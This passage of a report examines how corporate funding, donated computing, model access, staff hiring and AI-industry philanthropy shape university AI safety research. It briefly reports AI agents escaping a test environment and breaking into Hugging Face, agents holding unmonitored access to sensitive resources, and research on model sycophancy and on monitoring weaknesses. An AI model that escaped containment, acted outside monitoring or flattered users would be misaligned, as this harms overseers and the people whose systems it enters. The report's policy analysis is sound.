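A newer study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), counted papers instead of careers and found a much smaller number. It used the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that thanked a company for funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022.

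Acknowledgements leave out much of the company funding that researchers receive. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they could find only 14% of the editors' years of company funding in published acknowledgements and public lists of awards. If AI researchers leave out a similar share, the 10% figure is far too low.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest several reasons, including that companies recruit people who are already well known and release software that other researchers then have to cite. They report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, which means that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation (0.133 squared), not the 13.3% they state.

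Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI safety professors. It would not be hard to make, since so few people work on AI safety in universities.

### What company and university researchers study

The most detailed comparison of safety research by companies and universities is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025, and the researchers classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

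The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and pre-release testing of models. Universities did nearly all the recent work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers on generative AI, and 6% of university ones, dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across all the papers on generative AI, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. A doctoral student catching up on the field would mostly be reading research on topics companies had chosen, even if companies had no influence over what professors studied.

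Strauss and colleagues conclude that commercial incentives increasingly shape what the companies study. Their paper counts support this in some areas but not in others. The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 to 8). On accuracy, which includes the tendency of models to make things up, the companies published 24 papers and the universities 28, so the topic made up about twice as large a share of the companies' research. Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour made up almost the same tiny share for both. Companies seem quite willing to study faults that make the product worse for the customer, and less interested in studying harm to other people.

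The method also has weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues chose papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, then used OpenAI's language models to confirm the selection and sort the papers into eight categories. They report no check by human readers. The models put several papers on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, under alignment. The study counts alignment as work done before release, although sycophancy matters mainly when people use the product. The researchers found these papers again with a separate keyword search.

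A company's citation total can depend on a single paper. The data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, which is the study's most serious limitation for judging company money. A Berkeley professor with a Google grant counts as a university researcher, so the study can show what companies do with their own staff but not how their grants affect researchers elsewhere. Even for the companies' own papers, Strauss and colleagues think worries about existential risk shaped the agenda alongside commercial motives. A company whose founders sincerely fear losing control of AI would also publish a lot on alignment.

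University research on harm to users would be scarce even if no company had ever given a professor a grant, because researchers had other reasons to avoid studying people who use AI products. Bo and colleagues interviewed one researcher who had fully planned a $300,000 study of human interaction with AI but could not run it after the loss of a major grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. In the survey, lack of time was the worst obstacle to research with human subjects, followed by lack of money. Some students' supervisors also discouraged it.

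### Changing minds or choosing them

Company money can do harm even when it doesn't change any researcher's conclusions, because a company can change a field by choosing whom to support. Many academics who take company money would say, probably truthfully, that it has never changed theirs.

Suppose 100 professors work on AI safety. Half study how to make models follow instructions, and the other half study whether chatbots manipulate people. Each publishes two papers a year. A company then funds 20 of the professors who study instruction-following, and each hires students and publishes twice as many papers. The field now publishes 140 papers a year on following instructions and 100 on manipulation. Instruction-following's share of papers has risen from 50% to 58%, though nobody has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe. After ten years, the gap could be even larger among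 newly trained researchers, because the funded professors have trained more of them.

The drug trials are a reason to expect both kinds of influence at once. Oostrom found that companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker ones for comparison, and that the same drug looked better against the same competitors when its maker paid for the trial. The two kinds of influence need different remedies, because a good contract can protect a professor from pressure but can't help the 50 professors whom the company never wanted to fund, who need money from somebody else.

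Technology companies also argue that funding can bias the groups that receive it when that argument helps them. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google dismissed criticism from the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, by pointing out that Google's rival Oracle had funded the group.

Companies could also be right about which problems matter. They see how millions of people use their models, and often learn of a new kind of failure months before any professor does. If they fund work on that failure, their grantees' topics will differ from everyone else's because the grantees are better informed. Professors' own choices are also an imperfect standard, since professors are rewarded for working on problems with a convenient test.

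### The case for taking the money

Company funding can benefit research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), which is generally critical of tech companies, accepts that working with them gives academics data they could not get elsewhere and helps academic ideas reach products. Large sponsors can also pay for careful work, as the better blinding in company drug trials shows. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed thought companies doing risky research should become more academic, which would be hard if academics refused to work with them.

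Companies do sometimes publish findings that make their products look bad. Strauss and colleagues list papers by Anthropic researchers showing that language models tend to flatter users. One found that the human ratings used in training were a likely cause, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Another found that more training on such ratings could make some behaviour worse, for instance by leading models to express stronger political views. Anthropic trains its own models with human feedback, so both findings reflected badly on its products.

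But these papers came from inside the company, which could decide whether and when to release them. Companies don't always want such candour. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Better evidence would be a clear case of a university team taking an AI company's money and then publishing something that embarrassed the company, but that is much harder to find. Such cases may be rare, or they may attract little notice because nobody tries to stop publication.

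If researchers refuse company money and nobody replaces it, the field does less research, and the people who would have done it may take jobs at the companies. Public money can also influence research. *How governments influence public health research* describes a review prompted by the concern that governments, too, can push research away from normal academic practice. A government that wants to attract AI companies might not welcome a finding that their models are unsafe.

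### How much of this applies to AI safety

There is no direct proof yet that company grants have changed university research on AI safety in any of these ways. The effect on which questions researchers study has the most support. Company and university researchers publish on different topics, and the pattern in social media research involves some of the same companies. It is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, that a grant would change a professor's choice of topic.

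The effects on results and publication are inferred from medicine and could be weaker or stronger in AI safety. They could be weaker because an outsider can rerun a test on a freely available model in an afternoon, while nobody can cheaply repeat a drug trial with 500 patients. They could be stronger because drug trials now have registers and standard measures of success, while a safety researcher can usually choose the test after seeing which one the method passes. Outsiders also can't rerun tests on a company's unreleased models without its permission.

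The effect of company funding on university hiring is unknown. American data suggest that company money draws people out of universities, but nobody seems to have compared the AI safety candidates that departments appoint with the ones they turn down.

Some effects of company funding would be inexpensive to study. Any company that invites professors to apply for safety grants has a list of those who narrowly missed getting one. If the company shared that list, researchers could compare what those applicants and the grant recipients publish over the next five years.

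## Dependence on companies for computing power, model access and staff

A professor who refuses every company grant may still run experiments on donated chips, test a model that its developer can withdraw, and lose a doctoral student to that developer halfway through the project. Counting who paid for which papers would not reveal these forms of dependence.

Companies dominate the most expensive part of AI research. In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence university research on AI, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026). The paper also cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which found that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. But most safety researchers need only enough computing power to study a notable model, not to build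 one.

### What safety experiments cost

An experiment on a model that somebody else has trained can be very cheap. Suppose renting one AI chip costs $3 an hour, a rough figure that varies with the chip and contract length. Each half-hour training run in Chen and colleagues' study of automated research would then cost $1.50. The roughly 150 runs for one fault would cost about $225, much less than the $960 for the agents that designed them.

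Large open models usually need several chips at once. A machine with eight chips would cost $24 an hour, or about $4,000 for a week of continuous use. Many university groups could afford that a few times a year.

Research on training itself costs much more. To find out whether a change early in training makes a model more honest, a researcher has to train at least two models from the start, and very small ones may not behave like the models people use. If the computing for a leading model costs $300 million, a model trained for 1% of that costs $3 million. Comparing five training methods at that scale would cost $15 million, three times the $5 million endowment that could support a professor permanently.

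| Work | Rough cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Salaries and almost no computing | Assumption |
| One attempt at retraining a small open model | $1.50 | Half an hour on one chip at $3 an hour |
| A typical computational paper | Under $1,000 | One researcher's estimate to Bo and colleagues |
| A week of experiments on a large open model | $4,000 | Eight chips at $3 an hour |
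| A study with human participants | $300,000 | One planned study that Bo and colleagues describe |
| Comparing five ways of training a model from the start | $15 million | 1% of the assumed cost of a leading model, five times |

The estimate of under $1,000 a paper presumably leaves out salaries and any computers the university already owns. Chesterman and Loy report that participation in the leading AI conferences now correlates strongly with access to specialised chips. Rich universities also recruit stronger researchers, so chips probably explain only part of the correlation. Even so, a junior professor who needs to take part in those conferences to get tenure has a reason to care who supplies the computing power.

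### Who decides how researchers use the chips

CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker pledged computing worth that amount, over five years, to British research on AI safety and security. At $3 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 1,900 chips running continuously, or 19 for each of 100 research groups. That is generous for experiments on open models, but training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips. The actual number available to researchers depends on the price Nvidia used to value the pledge.

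It is not yet clear who will choose the projects. Nvidia says most of the computing is for the wider British safety and security community, and the rest is for Imperial College London, the Oxford-led British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) and a laboratory led by University College London. Nvidia will pay British cloud companies to provide the computing, but it had not yet agreed on the providers or commercial terms, and it named no committee to judge applications. About a week later, Imperial had not disclosed which projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in the college's student newspaper.

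However, Nvidia has already chosen the subject. The computing is for research on AI agents, including how to secure them, how to make open models secure and how to counter real-world threats. Some of the work will use Nvidia's security software. A researcher studying whether lonely people become dependent on chatbots might not qualify. A researcher studying whether governments should restrict the sale of AI chips probably wouldn't either, and Nvidia would have an obvious interest in the answer.

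The pledge also pays for chips but not for people. According to the University of Oxford (2026), BOLD plans to start with 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students, and has £2 million for hiring the students. Split evenly among those 18, that would be about £111,000 each, compared with roughly £160,000 of public money per student at York's doctoral centre. British groups could end up with too few researchers to use the computing power they have.

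A second large gift comes from the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. By May 2026, the foundation had donated $108.3 million in computing time to universities and nonprofit research institutes for open science and AI research in general, according to Observer. It buys the time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's technology and received a $2 billion investment from Nvidia in January. The gift therefore also sends business to one of Nvidia's customers. Private foundations normally choose their own recipients, so a university that receives computing time this year has no claim to more next year.

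Public facilities make these decisions differently. Empire AI, the New York partnership that will supply the Binghamton centre, gives access to researchers at its member institutions once it has approved their projects. Binghamton's professors and students already lead ten approved projects on Empire AI's first supercomputer, Observer reports. A researcher at a university outside the partnership can't simply buy access.

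The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 under the National Science Foundation. Researchers submit proposals to this public programme instead of asking a company. But companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to contribute some of the chips, cloud credits and access to models. If they stopped contributing, the programme would still choose the projects but have less to give them.

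Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol also uses Nvidia chips, but its users depend less on the supplier, which can't take back a machine after selling it or reject a project that criticises its products. The machine will become outdated, though, and the government will then have to decide whether to buy another, so a research group can expect access for years but not permanently.

Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should help govern these shared facilities as well as use them, because academic habits of openness and replication could influence how the facilities allocate and audit computing time. For AI safety, who sits on the allocation committee may matter as much as the size of the machine. A committee of people who build larger models could reasonably rank a replication of an old safety result below a new model for drug discovery.

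### What outsiders can study

Researchers need models to run as well as computing power. They can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training, and keep it permanently, so the developer can't end their work by closing an account. They can study the model's internal parts, deliberately train a fault into or out of it, and rerun exactly the same experiment five years later.

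Researchers can't tell from a model's published weights how it came to behave as it does. Chesterman and Loy note that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the tests they used, which critics call open-washing. If an open model flatters its users, for example, a researcher can measure the flattery and look for the internal features connected with it, but can't search the withheld training data for the examples the model learned it from.

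Most of the strongest models are available only through a public interface, where the researcher sends text and receives the model's reply. Researchers can use this to test whether a model gives dangerous instructions, deceives a user or behaves differently when it appears to be observed, but they usually can't determine why it does so. For example, if the model refuses a request, the refusal may come from its training or from a separate filter added by the company, and an outsider often can't tell which.

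The company can also change the model between two experiments or retire it before a referee asks for a further test. Chesterman and Loy point out that researchers at poorer universities often rely on free versions, which companies can restrict or withdraw at any time. A pricing decision may therefore end the project of a group with no company grant.

Researchers need access to the company itself to answer some questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some information removed, covers models the company had not released and its systems for monitoring AI agents at work inside the company. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report discusses an instance in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring, which nobody could have discovered by sending questions to a public chatbot.

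Outsiders who can't study unreleased models can also misjudge the pace of AI progress. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the argument that progress sped up with one model, Claude Mythos, but otherwise kept its old pace no longer works once internal models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument. An economist could therefore analyse every public test score correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about how much time universities have.

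### Permission to test a model

Researchers who use a company's public interface must accept its terms of service. These terms commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards or extracting information about how it works, and they let the company suspend accounts that break the rules. A safety researcher who tries to get a model to explain how to build a weapon, in order to report the weakness, can look the same to the company as someone who wants to build one.

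In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that these rules discourage good-faith testing because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and a technical safe harbour, which protects the same researchers from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court, and a doctoral student doesn't have time to wait six months for an appeal.

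Longpre and colleagues saw a conflict of interest in letting the company decide who counts as a researcher. A university or another independent body could vouch for applicants instead, though this would suit a professor with a university email address better than an independent tester who may be just as skilled. Companies can fairly object that a criminal could pose as a researcher and that some requests are dangerous whoever makes them. A safe harbour could reasonably require extra checks for work on biological weapons while protecting tests for flattery or bias.

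In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from US copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks so they could test AI systems for bias and other faults. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because the problems the researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms. Changing copyright law would therefore not be enough. A law that protected good-faith testers from both lawsuits and account closures would address the problem more directly.

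### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Even an invited evaluator may be unable to publish the most important evidence. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report on different terms.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful professor who had only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find the mistake.

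Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions. The reviewers could therefore say publicly that their view of the monitoring had worsened, but other researchers still couldn't examine the examples and decide whether they agreed.

The second review had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The wider project involved about 11 weeks of data analysis and staff interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might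 already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration in Anthropic's research, and Zvi notes that they removed the analysis of what might slow it down. Disclosing the redactions is more useful than hiding them because readers know where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR on the point they would most want to check.

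Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people, and that other details, such as how much computing power the company uses, are commercially sensitive. But an outsider who sees only that something has been left out can't tell whether the omission protects the public or mainly protects Anthropic.

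In the same October announcement, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations. It named no university. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR goes further and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News reports that companies have given it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. If a company withdrew this support, METR's salaries would not be affected, but its work could become considerably harder.

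Working with several companies reduces the risk of depending on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risks from AI agents inside their companies. If one refused to take part again, METR could continue with the other three, and the refusal would stand out.

Current arrangements for confidential access suit university researchers poorly. A doctoral student who spends a year on confidential data could lose a thesis chapter to redaction, and a junior professor can't ask a tenure committee to judge findings that must stay secret. A tenured professor could more easily spend a sabbatical year with an evaluator such as METR, but the evaluator would choose the research questions, and the professor would probably still be bound by confidentiality after returning to the university.

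### When professors and graduates leave

A company can also weaken a university group by hiring from it. Four frontier companies employ roughly twice as many full-time safety staff as the 2025 list includes from universities worldwide.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin examined what happens to students when AI professors leave for industry. They used online career profiles to find professors who left American and Canadian universities between 2004 and 2018. An early version of the study counted no departures in 2004 and 41 in 2018. Gofman and Jin compared how many AI companies the students of different universities went on to found, and how much money those companies raised.

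Students at universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear when the professors who left had tenure, worked at top universities or specialised in deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models. Gofman and Jin found the evidence most consistent with students having learned less about AI. Their further tests made it unlikely that the professors had simply been leaving universities or cities already in decline.

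AI safety needs researchers more than founders, so start-ups are a poor measure of its success. The loss of teaching when professors leave matters more, and it would probably be worse in a small field. If one of a department's ten machine learning professors leaves, the other nine can take over the students, but if its only AI safety professor leaves, the students may have to change subject.

For *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked researchers' careers through the employers listed on their papers. They estimated that researchers were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning or had more citations. Companies therefore tend to take the people whom a new field most needs as supervisors, referees and members of hiring committees. After the move, a researcher's citations rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed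 in industry.

Both studies mostly cover the years before ChatGPT, and neither separates safety researchers from other researchers. New graduates were also moving to industry in those years. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011.

Pay is one reason. Chen and colleagues assumed that a safety researcher costs $150 an hour. That comes to about $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours, compared with about $169,000 for a new assistant professor. The comparison is rough, because an hourly cost isn't the same as a salary, but matching the higher figure would take an extra $131,000 a year, or another $2.9 million of endowment for each post at a 4.5% payout. Company shares could widen the gap much further. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing for a stock market debut that Scripps News reported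 might be the largest ever.

The pay gap starts before researchers become professors. The MATS stipend is $1,250 a week, while a doctoral student on $40,000 a year receives about $770. Universities can't compete on pay, so they have to offer something companies don't, such as the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. That freedom is less attractive if researchers can't get access to the model they want to study.

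When a safety researcher leaves a university for a frontier company, the field may lose less than the university does. The researcher can work on unreleased models and may persuade colleagues to fix a problem that a professor could only write about. Former students inside a company can also help their old supervisors get access. Some professors keep a part-time university post, so they can still teach, but their students then have a supervisor who may own shares in the company they study. In each case, the public loses someone who could criticise the company without first asking its permission.

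### Research that needs little help from companies

University groups can avoid much of this dependence by choosing questions that require little from companies. A logician working on one of Levine's open problems needs little beyond a salary and colleagues, and someone who studies deception in small open models needs a few thousand dollars of computing. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and concentrate on judging research, documenting where data and results come from, and asking inconvenient questions.

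The main weakness of small-model work is that its results may not hold for larger models. A group can partly check this by repeating an experiment on open models of several sizes. If a method for reducing deception works less well as the models get larger, it will probably work poorly on frontier models. If it keeps working, the group can test the same behaviour in a commercial model through its public interface, which is the only step that depends on the company. This approach would not reveal a fault that appears only in the largest models.

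Studies of people who use AI also need little company help in principle. Universities have an advantage in running them because nonprofits and companies often lack formal ethics committees to review research on human subjects. A policy manager at one nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that the organisation funds student fellowships at universities for this reason, and because research there is more neutral.

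But these studies are slow and expensive. The $300,000 project in the cost table would have cost as much as 300 computational papers, though each figure comes from a single interviewee. Other researchers described ethics reviews that interrupted their work, trouble reaching doctors and patients, and fraudulent volunteers who forced one team to recruit several times. One thought a study in a real workplace or clinic might take ten times as long as an easier design and still include fewer people.

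Donated computing doesn't lower these costs. Nvidia's $50 million a year would pay for about 165 studies of this size if it came as cash, but researchers can't pay participants with computing time. Free computing therefore gives a professor with a small budget another reason to test how models behave rather than study how they affect people.

If a company replaces its chatbot halfway through a six-month study, the researchers may no longer know which version affected their participants. Running the study on an open model avoids this, because the team can keep the same version throughout. But the participants would then be using a less familiar product, so the team would have to show that the results also apply to the chatbots people normally use.

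## Assembling funding that no single source can withdraw

Cash can pay for salaries and volunteers, which donated chips can't, but most of the cash available to academic AI safety runs out within five years, whoever gives it. Professors can't change that, but they can try to keep their grants from all ending at once, which takes more than having many funders.

### What each source offers

Research councils are public bodies that pay for projects other scientists have judged worthwhile. In the United States, the main one for computer science is the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its award for junior professors pays at least $400,000 over five years, enough for about one doctoral student at a time once the university has taken its overhead. The European Research Council pays €1.5 million for a junior researcher and up to €2.5 million for a senior one, also over five years.

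Foundations decide faster but usually commit for less time. Schmidt Sciences, founded by Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave $10 million to its first 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. The same year, Coefficient Giving planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research through its *Request for Proposals*.

Much larger sums are available to people who leave universities. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, advertised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, offers founders of new safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build on it. A professor who could win $370,000 for a campus project might reasonably consider resigning to apply for about fifty times as much.

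The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owned about a quarter of it after the company's 2025 restructuring. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Only part of that could reach academic AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 448* reported that in August the foundation was hiring people to run programmes on the economics of advanced AI, diseases, and formal methods (mathematical proof that software does what its designers intended). Formal methods fit well in computer science departments.

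Company grants to individual researchers tend to be small and consist of computing resources. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's training service for safety research on models with published weights.

| Source | Size | Usual length | What it pays for | Effect of recent US cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | At least $400,000 for a junior professor's award | Three to five years | Students, equipment, overhead | Cancelled more than 1,500 grants in 2025 |
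| European Research Council | €1.5–2.5 million per grant | Five years | One professor's team | Offers up to €2 million extra to people who move to Europe |
| UK AI Security Institute | £27 million through its Alignment Project | Fixed projects | Alignment research | None directly |
| Coefficient Giving | About $2 billion in 2026, half of it for global health | Usually one to three years | Projects and new organisations | More requests from other causes, especially foreign aid |
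| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in its first safety round | Usually one to three years | University projects | Probably more applicants |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in 2026, for all causes | No settled pattern | Health, economics, security | Too new to tell |
| Company grants | From $50,000 in credits to Nvidia's $250 million pledge | Months to five years | Mostly computing | More influence where public money shrinks |
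| State budgets | $5 million at Buffalo, $25 million at Binghamton | Three years, or one payment | Buildings, equipment, first salaries | New York has expanded its spending |
| Tuition | About $1.6 million a year from 40 students paying $40,000 | As long as students enrol | Permanent salaries | Fewer new students from abroad |

Tuition is the only source in the table that ordinarily pays for permanent posts. If half of that $1.6 million reached the department, it would more than cover the salaries and benefits of four junior professors at $169,000 each. But American master's programmes in computing rely heavily on foreign students, and the Institute of International Education found 17% fewer new international students at American universities in autumn 2025 than a year earlier. If a university relies on a new AI degree to support its professors, their funding will depend on visa policy as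 well as on demand for the subject.

Federal grants used to look like the steady part of a professor's income, but in 2025 researchers learned that a grant they had already won could be cancelled. The NSF ended more than 1,500 that were under way, many of them on subjects the new administration disliked, including misinformation. A safety researcher who studies whether chatbots mislead voters works on a closely related subject. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by 57%, but Congress refused and gave it about $8.75 billion, roughly 3% less than before.

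Holding grants from several federal agencies may also protect a researcher less than it seems to, because the government can freeze them all at once. In April 2025 it froze more than $2.2 billion of Harvard's grants and contracts from several agencies. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful, but not until September.

### Philanthropy at one remove from the companies

Foundations are less independent of AI companies than they look, because most of the large private funders of AI safety made their money, or expect to make it, from companies that build AI. Coefficient's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now develops leading models. Schmidt's came from Google. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's earliest donors, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its share of OpenAI.

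These holdings also overlap. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the price Anthropic sold its shares for in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anyone who owns Google shares therefore owns a little of Anthropic too. If a professor has grants from Schmidt Sciences and from an Anthropic employee, a bad year for Anthropic would hurt both funders.

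Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, is an example of this dependence. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on site with two researchers from METR. Redwood had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, so OpenAI was apparently not paying for the scrutiny itself. But TNW argues that the next wave of such grants will come from shares in the companies under investigation. If AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just when checking was most needed.

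The first half of that argument is sound, but the second is less certain because it depends on why the shares fell. If progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away and checking them would be less urgent. But if the shares fell because companies were fighting over a shrinking market, those companies might cut their own safety staff first, which would make outside researchers more important.

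A foundation could also hesitate to fund research that might damage an investment it holds. The Coefficient donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and Moskovitz has said they get no personal benefit from it. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a Substack writer's allegation that this wealth supports METR and that METR reviews Anthropic favourably because of it. Protos did not check the allegation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself.

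METR's published work fits the allegation poorly. In its October review, METR reported that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an evaluator trying to protect the company's share price would be unlikely to write. Still, a charity whose assets rise and fall with one company has a reason to care how that company does, even if nobody connected with the charity can get rich. An evaluator that refuses company money would do well to publish what its donors own.

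### Forty billion dollars a year, on certain conditions

The amounts could soon be far larger. Berger told Semafor that new donors from the AI industry might give away around $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The estimate builds on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to $37 billion.

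Berger attached two conditions, that both companies would list on the stock market in 2026 and that the donors would spend as fast as Ransohoff assumed. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich doubted the second in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with Berger from July. He said that even the very rich have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield less than $6 billion a year.

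Reich particularly dislikes donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors the whole tax deduction at once and let them choose the charities later, with no deadline. He said wealth advisers are already selling them to Anthropic staff. Berger thought the problem was smaller, because these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answered that some people leave the money untouched for life, which the average doesn't show. They may both be right, and a university hoping for a gift can't tell which kind of donor it is dealing with.

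Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised more than $107 billion, including a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the most any stock market listing has raised (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at about $38 billion. The pledge's value roughly tripled in eight months without any new promises.

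The pledge can shrink just as easily. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, and by 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, below the offer price (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*). The pledge is worth $112 billion at $83 a share, so each dollar change in the share price changes its value by about $1.35 billion. It therefore lost around $20 billion in under a week, ten times what Coefficient expects to give to all causes in 2026. New shares often swing wildly in their first days, so the fall is weak evidence of where the price will settle, but it does show how hard it would be to plan a thirty-year professorship around the pledge.

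Very little of the money is available yet. Employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but agreements with the banks prevent the sale of most other shares for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027. The limit for the founders is 365 days, though they sold about 23 million shares, worth roughly $1.9 billion, in the listing itself. After the restrictions end, donors still have to choose a cause, find somebody to assess proposals and sign agreements. A department that hopes to hire in September 2027 shouldn't count on any of this money.

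Berger expected the OpenAI Foundation to account for the other half, roughly, of the new assets, but that half has been delayed because OpenAI now hopes to list in 2027. The foundation can give before then, as its plans for 2026 show, but selling a large part of its stake will probably be easier once there is a public market.

Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and says that about a fifth of its shares will go to the public good, including the founders' pledges and its matching of employees' gifts. At the offer price the fund would hold between $55 billion and $75 billion, depending on how one counts the shares. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* describes the fund as an entity within the company, so even a large grant from the fund would be company money for a researcher who wants to criticise Anthropic.

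AI safety will have to compete for the rest. Berger points out that the American foreign aid cuts of 2025 also came to roughly $40 billion a year, so donors who care about global poverty could spend everything on replacing the lost aid. Many of Anthropic's staff have ties to effective altruism, which favours global health and animal welfare alongside AI safety.

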